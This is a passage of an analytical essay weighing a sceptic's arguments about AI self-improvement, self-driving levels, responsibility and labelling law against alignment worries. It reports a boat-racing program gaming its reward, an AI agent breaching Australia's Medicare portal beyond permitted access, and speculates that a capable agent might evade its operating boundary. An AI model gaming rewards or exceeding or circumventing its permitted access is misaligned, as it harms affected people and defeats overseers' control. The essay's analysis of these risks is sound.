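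Google DeepMind looked for that effect in its own work and found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Yet in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's senior leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*.

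The October finding deserves more weight for the period it covers because, unlike Kavukcuoglu's remark, it rests on measurements. Both could be true if things changed in the autumn. The need for people to steer most changes isn't clear support for Bartlett, because it doesn't show that they supplied anything a computer never could. They may have been catching mistakes or choosing between priorities.

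In Mind Matters' *Will AI Replace Developers?* (2024), Bartlett argues that a developer's most important job is to negotiate the specification, for example by asking how people might abuse a feature or whether it conflicts with another one. He recalls a marketing employee he calls Frank, who built an application with a "no code" tool and unknowingly exposed every user's personal information, prompting the government of Singapore to complain to the company. The tool had worked as intended, but Frank had not seen what his choices implied. Bartlett says his own job is safe even if AI learns to write software from a complete and precise specification, because nobody has ever given him one.

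The large software rewrites of 2026 do not refute Bartlett's article, because a rewrite is the unusual case in which something close to a complete specification exists: the old program shows what the new one should do. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner describes moving Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, to another programming language. The original had about 535,000 lines of code, and one engineer supervising Claude finished the job in 11 days. GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of code in about three and a half months. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, November 2026) reports that one engineer, backed by a team, drove most of the work, and that he estimated it would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

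They do matter for self-improvement. Much AI research is more like a rewrite than like Frank's application, since it often aims for a better score on an existing test. Bartlett also gives no reason why a machine could not learn to negotiate a specification. Drexler's list of tasks for AI services includes interpreting people's requests and asking for clarification.

### Ewert's limit on what an algorithm can create

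Winston Ewert, a contributor to the Discovery Institute's book *Minding the Brain* (2023), uses the halting problem to argue against AI self-improvement. In a podcast summarised in Mind Matters' *AGI, the Halting Problem and the Human Mind*, he argues that an algorithm can only create an algorithm less sophisticated than itself. If so, an AI could never build an intelligence greater than its own, and the singularity would be impossible. Ewert acknowledges that this conclusion is his own and goes beyond the accepted proof.

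Ewert and Bartlett reach similar conclusions from conflicting views of the mind. Ewert holds that human thought is computational and has its own limits, while Bartlett models it as an oracle that no computer can match. They cannot both be right about people, so their agreement about machines is weaker evidence than it appears.

Whether Ewert's principle is true depends on what "sophisticated" means. If it means a program's length or complexity, the principle is false, because a few lines of code can print every possible program in turn, including far more complex ones, although the code cannot pick out the good ones.

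If a program instead counts as more sophisticated when it can settle more halting questions, something close to Ewert's principle is true. If program A can build program B unaided, A can also run B, so given enough time A can settle every question that B can. But in this sense a short learning program is already as sophisticated as anything it will become after years of training. An AI could design successors that were faster than itself and better at every practical task without breaking this rule. Real AI systems also learn from data about the world, so they do not have to build their successors unaided.

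When the interviewer asked about language models such as ChatGPT, Ewert said that he was impressed but that they fit his prediction that AI will keep growing more sophisticated without surpassing human intelligence. Since his principle allows an AI to outdo its makers at any particular task, it is hard to say what progress would count against this prediction.

### Thorstad's doubts about growth

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts the singularity without making any claim about the mind. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but questions whether it would then keep improving fast enough, for long enough, to become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

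That would take extraordinary growth, and he thinks claiming it requires extraordinary evidence. Past growth is a poor guide because many things grow explosively for a while and then level off. For example, a well-known 1960 model projected that the world's population would become infinite by 2026.

Thorstad also argues that good ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s it produced less than one. Computer chips kept improving between 1971 and 2014 only because higher research spending made up for an eighteen-fold fall in research productivity. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first, and says a cleverer fisherman would face the same problem. He is right, but in an intelligence explosion the number and speed of researchers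 would also grow. The results of the models described earlier depend on whether that growth outpaces the scarcity of ideas.

Bottlenecks are a stronger reason for doubt. If AI made nine-tenths of a process instantaneous and left the rest unchanged, the whole would go only ten times faster. This could explain why AI has come to write most of Google DeepMind's code without noticeably speeding up the company's progress. If people did have to supply certain insights, as Bartlett proposes, that would be one more bottleneck. It would slow the loop, but AI research might still go many times faster than it does now. Physical limits on energy, materials and the size of transistors would slow it further.

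Thorstad's last reason is that huge increases in computing power have produced much smaller gains in performance. In Go, chess and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing power has led to only linear improvement. He invites defenders of the singularity to name a plausible measure of intelligence that has grown exponentially, and says nobody has named one.

METR's time horizon is now a candidate. If it doubles every 3.6 months, it will grow about a thousandfold in three years. Thorstad could answer that task length is not the same as intelligence, and that this curve may flatten like the others. Both replies are reasonable, but they will become harder to defend if the trend continues for several more years. No such trend could count against Bartlett's strict claim, because a model could complete longer and longer tasks without supplying an axiom.

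Thorstad says that people who predict catastrophe without a singularity, as Krakovna does, have more to prove, though he does not say that AI is safe without one. They need to explain how an AI could dominate the world if it emerged slowly enough for rivals to compete and governments to react. They also need to show that an AI without godlike abilities could destroy humanity or permanently disempower it, which is much harder than showing that it could crash a market or misfire a weapon. And if the danger is distant, they need to explain why people should work on it now, when later generations will know more. That last demand is somewhat weaker than it was in 2024, because AI systems can now do several days of skilled software work on their own.

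## The dangers Bartlett does see, and what follows for alignment

In May 2019 Mind Matters asked Bartlett about Krakovna's warning that advanced AI would seek resources and protect itself. He answered that the danger comes from the people using the machine. He worries that people who think their tool is "making inferences, making decisions, and acting virtuously" will expect the wrong things of it and misuse its results.

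### Output mistaken for knowledge

Bartlett calls the illusion of knowledge the biggest danger of machine learning. People can combine one piece of knowledge with others and reuse it on new problems, but he says a machine-learning system produces only a statistical correlation, which is unlikely to mean much beyond itself. He considers it a logical fallacy to treat the output as more than a correlation. He also thinks AI harms people when it replaces their thinking instead of assisting it.

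Bartlett gives an example in *The Need for Accountability in AI-Generated Content* (Mind Matters, 2023). The technology site CNET published 77 articles generated with AI and had to correct 41 of them. One listed the yearly earnings on a $10,000 deposit at 3% interest as $10,300 instead of $300.

As a general claim about machine learning, though, this is too sweeping. Lean's checking lets mathematicians build on a proof, such as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge released in November 2026, as they would on any other. The three OpenAI papers retracted over a sign error had no Lean code. Bartlett's warning therefore holds in a narrower form, that fluent output isn't knowledge until a person or a reliable procedure has checked it.

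### Programmed values mistaken for responsibility

Programmers can build moral rules into an AI system, and people may then treat it as a moral agent. Bartlett says moral responsibility lies "solely in the programmer or the user", and that it is dangerous for people to think programming these rules relieves them of it.

In 2019 Bartlett didn't say how to decide whether the programmer or the user is responsible, but his 2023 column gives some examples. He says that someone who writes an article with AI tools is as responsible for its mistakes as if they had made them themselves. For earnings reports that software fills in from a template, the responsible person could be the developer. For fully generated articles it should probably be the editor, who has to check them more closely because there is no human writer to rely on. Bartlett wants a named individual to be responsible in each case,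 not a committee. He seems to have in mind whoever was best placed to catch the mistake, though he never states this as a rule.

Others would assign some responsibility to the machine. *The AI Responsibility Dilemma* discusses a proposal by Danks and Kirby about a robotaxi that meets something its developers did not plan for, such as an oddly painted crosswalk. Under their proposal, the taxi itself is responsible if it then chooses an option nobody expected. The paper argues that this could give developers bad incentives. That seems right, because the less predictable a company's taxis were, the less it would have to answer for. This is a practical reason to agree with Bartlett, even for those who reject his views on the mind.

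### Self-driving cars as a test case

Bartlett has applied both ideas at length to self-driving cars. In Mind Matters' *Self-driving vehicles are just around the corner* (2018), he explains the levels of automation defined by SAE, the Society of Automotive Engineers:

| Level | What the system does | What the driver must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Controls either speed or direction | Be ready to take over at any time |
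| 2 | Takes full control in limited situations | Be ready to take over at any moment |
| 3 | Drives itself under set conditions | May look away, but must take over within seconds |
| 4 | Drives itself under set conditions and stops safely if nobody responds | Nothing, under those conditions |
| 5 | Drives anywhere, in any conditions | Choose the destination |

Engineers call the set conditions the operational design domain. It might be interstate highways, one mapped district or clear weather.

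Bartlett argues that the step from Level 4 to Level 5 self-driving is several orders of magnitude harder than all the other levels combined. A Level 5 car has to handle every driving situation, recognise which one it is in, and notice and manage the transition when that changes. With n situations there are n² − n possible transitions, so 4 situations give 12 and 10 give 90. He also expects more situations than anyone can list. In one of his first jobs, he programmed a shipping calculator using rules that a clerk assured him were complete. The day before it went live, he learned that other areas had different rules, which other employees handled.

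The arithmetic doesn't support such a strong conclusion. Bartlett says each new situation makes the project an order of magnitude harder, but an eleventh situation would raise the number of transitions only from 90 to 110. The count also matters less if a system learns to drive from examples, because nobody has to write code for each transition. The shipping calculator example is a better argument. Bartlett says every system he has worked on left some awkward cases to people, but a Level 5 car could not do that.

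His view hardened over time. In 2018 he said he was not calling the gap insurmountable. In Mind Matters' *Self-Driving Cars* (2020), he called it a "fundamental category mistake" to think that machines could act like humans. On the podcast in Mind Matters' *#8 AI 2020 Smash Hit* (2021), he said full Level 5 self-driving would probably never happen. He described Level 4 as an engineering project, because its designers know its scope and difficulties, and Level 5 as "a philosophy project", because it required machines that basically think like people and can deal with them socially.

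Bartlett accuses Tesla of selling the philosophy project as a product. His *Elon Musk Walks Back Full Self-Driving Claims* (Mind Matters, 2019) gives a timeline of the company's promises. In 2016 Musk said that within two years a Tesla would be able to drive itself across the country to its owner. In 2019 he promised a million robotaxis for 2020, then told investors that "feature-complete" self-driving would still need supervision. In 2020 a Munich court banned Tesla from advertising "full potential for autonomous driving" in Germany, though the ruling could still be appealed. Soon afterward, in *German Court Rules* (Mind Matters, 2020), Bartlett called the "full self-driving" marketing "simply a lie, and a dangerous one at that".

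Tesla warned drivers in its release notes that the software "may do the wrong thing at the worst time". Waymo, by contrast, put a notice on its steering wheels asking people to keep their hands off. A driver who believes Tesla's marketing and ignores its warning makes the mistake Bartlett described in 2019.

Bartlett also argued in Mind Matters' *Elon Musk* (2019) that Musk was shifting responsibility for his own software onto Tesla's customers. Musk had said that owners would have to accept a small risk of damage while their cars drove themselves around parking lots. A jury has since found Tesla partially liable for a fatal crash involving Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, and ordered it to pay more than $200 million, according to Techdirt's *Elon Says Teslas Drive Themselves*.

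In October 2020 Bartlett predicted that companies aiming directly for Level 5 would lose and those aiming for "an ever-expanding Level 4" would win. So far he has been right. Waymo had reached 14 cities by September 2026 (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026). That month it provided about 357,000 driverless rides a week in California alone (Hubbard, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, 2026).

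Tesla is well behind Waymo. Kothari reports in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that Tesla's robotaxi fleet has about 1,300 vehicles. Tesla announced in December that it had reached ten million miles, without making clear whether supervised miles count, while Waymo had passed 200 million by August. Tesla has also adopted the approach Bartlett recommended. Its robotaxis run inside mapped boundaries, and in Houston it had only 34 cars to cover the area, as Lambert noted in *Tesla makes another joke of its Robotaxi geofence expansion* (2026).

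Waymo still leaves awkward cases to people, as Bartlett would expect. In the third quarter of 2026, its remote staff helped cars in California about four times for every 100 rides.

But Waymo's success counts against Bartlett's explanation. He thought the biggest obstacle to Level 5 was that roads are built for human decision-making, yet Waymo's cars now handle many such roads without thinking like people. According to Engadget's *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation, what does it take*, Waymo can keep adding cities and types of weather and still be at Level 4, provided some boundary remains. Driverless cars could therefore go nearly everywhere people want, and put taxi drivers out of work, without ever reaching Level 5.

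### Bartlett's proposals for AI law

In January 2024 Bartlett turned these concerns into proposals in Mind Matters' *Framework for AI Legislation*. He first warns readers about the people who ask for regulation. Sam Bankman-Fried, who stole billions from his cryptocurrency customers, had been a leading advocate of regulating that industry. Bartlett is similarly sceptical when Musk calls for a pause in AI development or Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asks Congress to regulate him. He thinks they are ahead and want to make it illegal for anyone else to catch up.

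That is a good reason to read their proposals carefully, but not to dismiss the risk. A rule that suits OpenAI could still be a good one, and Krakovna made her case in 2015 as a university researcher with no commercial lead to protect.

Bartlett wants the government to require labels on AI-generated content, both visible to readers and embedded in the code of web pages. The labels would show which person or company, if any, stands behind the content. The US Federal Trade Commission would fine companies that left them out. Readers would know to look out for invented facts, and developers could avoid training new models on the output of old ones, which he says quickly makes models worse. Fisher (2024), in *Something AI Should Tell You*, also argues that public platforms should enforce a duty to label synthetic content, partly because labels could help people know what is true.

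The European Union's AI Act of 2024 comes close to this proposal. It requires providers to mark synthetic output in a machine-readable form. Publishers must also disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest unless a human has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility, an exception much like Bartlett's own distinction. The Act set August 2026 as the starting date, but the European Commission later proposed more time for systems already on the market. China has required visible and embedded labels since September 2025. Disclosure is patchy in the United States. By October 2026 the Wesleyan Media Project had found 220 political videos made at least partly with AI, more than 70% of them without disclosure (Fortune, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, October 2026).

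Bartlett's second proposal is clear responsibility for what AI produces. He objects to companies that use AI for an impressive demonstration and then excuse bad results with "it's just an AI". They could still sell software that only gives advice, but they would have to say so. If a product included another firm's AI, both firms would have to make clear which outputs came from AI and who was responsible for them.

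Since January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred companies that developed or used an AI system from defending themselves in court by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, make manufacturers liable for defective software. The FTC has subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026).

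On copyright, Bartlett thinks the answer is "somewhere in the middle". A model's internal representations derive in an important way from the works used to train it, but anyone may lawfully read public content and learn from it. He wanted legislators to draw the line because he expected courts to favour whoever could afford the more expensive lawyers.

US courts are drawing that line anyway. The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (November 2026) reports that in June 2025 two California judges accepted AI companies' defence of fair use, which allows some copying without permission. In September 2026 an appeals court rejected that defence for ROSS Intelligence, which had used summaries from the legal database Westlaw to train a rival search tool. ROSS was a start-up facing a much larger company, which fits Bartlett's fear. But Anthropic, which could afford good lawyers, paid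 $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books. The combined suits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending in November, according to the Authors Alliance's *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (November 2026).

Bartlett points out that his proposals would not limit the development of AI, which he calls "just a tool". They also include no safety tests before release and no rules for containing a system that misbehaves.

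### What this implies for alignment

Bartlett doesn't discuss alignment as a field in these articles, so what his argument implies for it has to be inferred. If a machine can't be a moral agent, programming it with good values will not make it trustworthy in the way a good person is, and people who think otherwise may supervise it too little. On this view, more effort should go into deciding who is responsible for each system, describing honestly what it can do, and keeping people in charge of difficult judgements. Bartlett objects to the belief that building moral rules into AI relieves people of responsibility, but he need not object to the rules themselves.

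Two of his colleagues answered the same Mind Matters question in 2019. Brendan Dixon feared that people would "stupidly cede control" to machines, partly for efficiency. That could happen without any machine trying to seize power. Holloway suggested that an AI that depended on human helpers would recognise that it needed them and would therefore work for human flourishing. This doesn't follow, because a system could need people's work without promoting anything else that matters to them.

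An alignment researcher can accept everything Bartlett says about moral agency and still think he has missed the main danger. A system can pursue the wrong goal without understanding anything, if "goal" just means the result it is optimised to produce. In *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described a program trained to play a boat-racing game. They rewarded it for the game's score, assuming this would reflect how well it raced. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly hit the same three targets. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, yet on average it scored 20% more than human players.

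The people who chose that reward were responsible for the result, but establishing that would not have made the boat race properly. The program could go wrong without anyone mistaking it for a moral agent. Bartlett could reply that the mistake was human and that people found it by watching the program play. That is a fair point about a game, but it is less reassuring when a system works on the open internet and can do damage before anyone notices.

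### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks with little supervision, breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026).

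Bartlett is right that people should answer for this. The agent can't compensate anyone or explain itself to a parliament, and people decide how quickly to tell a government about a breach.

But the breach does not fit his claim that the danger lies in what people falsely think AI can do, because this agent really could get into the portal. Naming a responsible person in advance would not have kept it out unless that person, or someone else, had restricted its access, trained it to respect limits or stopped it in time. Alignment and security researchers work on these problems. Still, the breach is only weak evidence for Krakovna's larger fear, because it does not show that the agent was trying to gain resources or would have resisted a shutdown.

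Accountability can help prevent harm, since a company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to avoid causing it. This deterrent weakens as the possible harm grows. No company can pay for damage worth many times its own value, and a catastrophe on the scale Krakovna fears might leave no court to order payment.

Both sides could still support several measures. Companies could report incidents promptly to the people affected. They could name a person responsible for each agent they deploy, with the authority to shut it down. They could also publish each agent's known failures along with its abilities and let outsiders test both.

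They could also treat agents more like Level 4 cars, by defining where an agent may act, testing it there and making it stop safely at the boundary. If problems appeared, they could shrink the permitted area, as Waymo did when it kept its cars off freeways for more than two months in 2026. Bartlett would probably see this as good engineering, and an alignment researcher could value it for limiting the damage from a wrong goal.

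They would probably disagree about how much protection the boundary gives. Unlike a robotaxi, which does not search for ways around the edge of its map, a capable agent might try to get around a boundary that stood between it and its goal. Its developers would therefore also need to know what goal it was pursuing.
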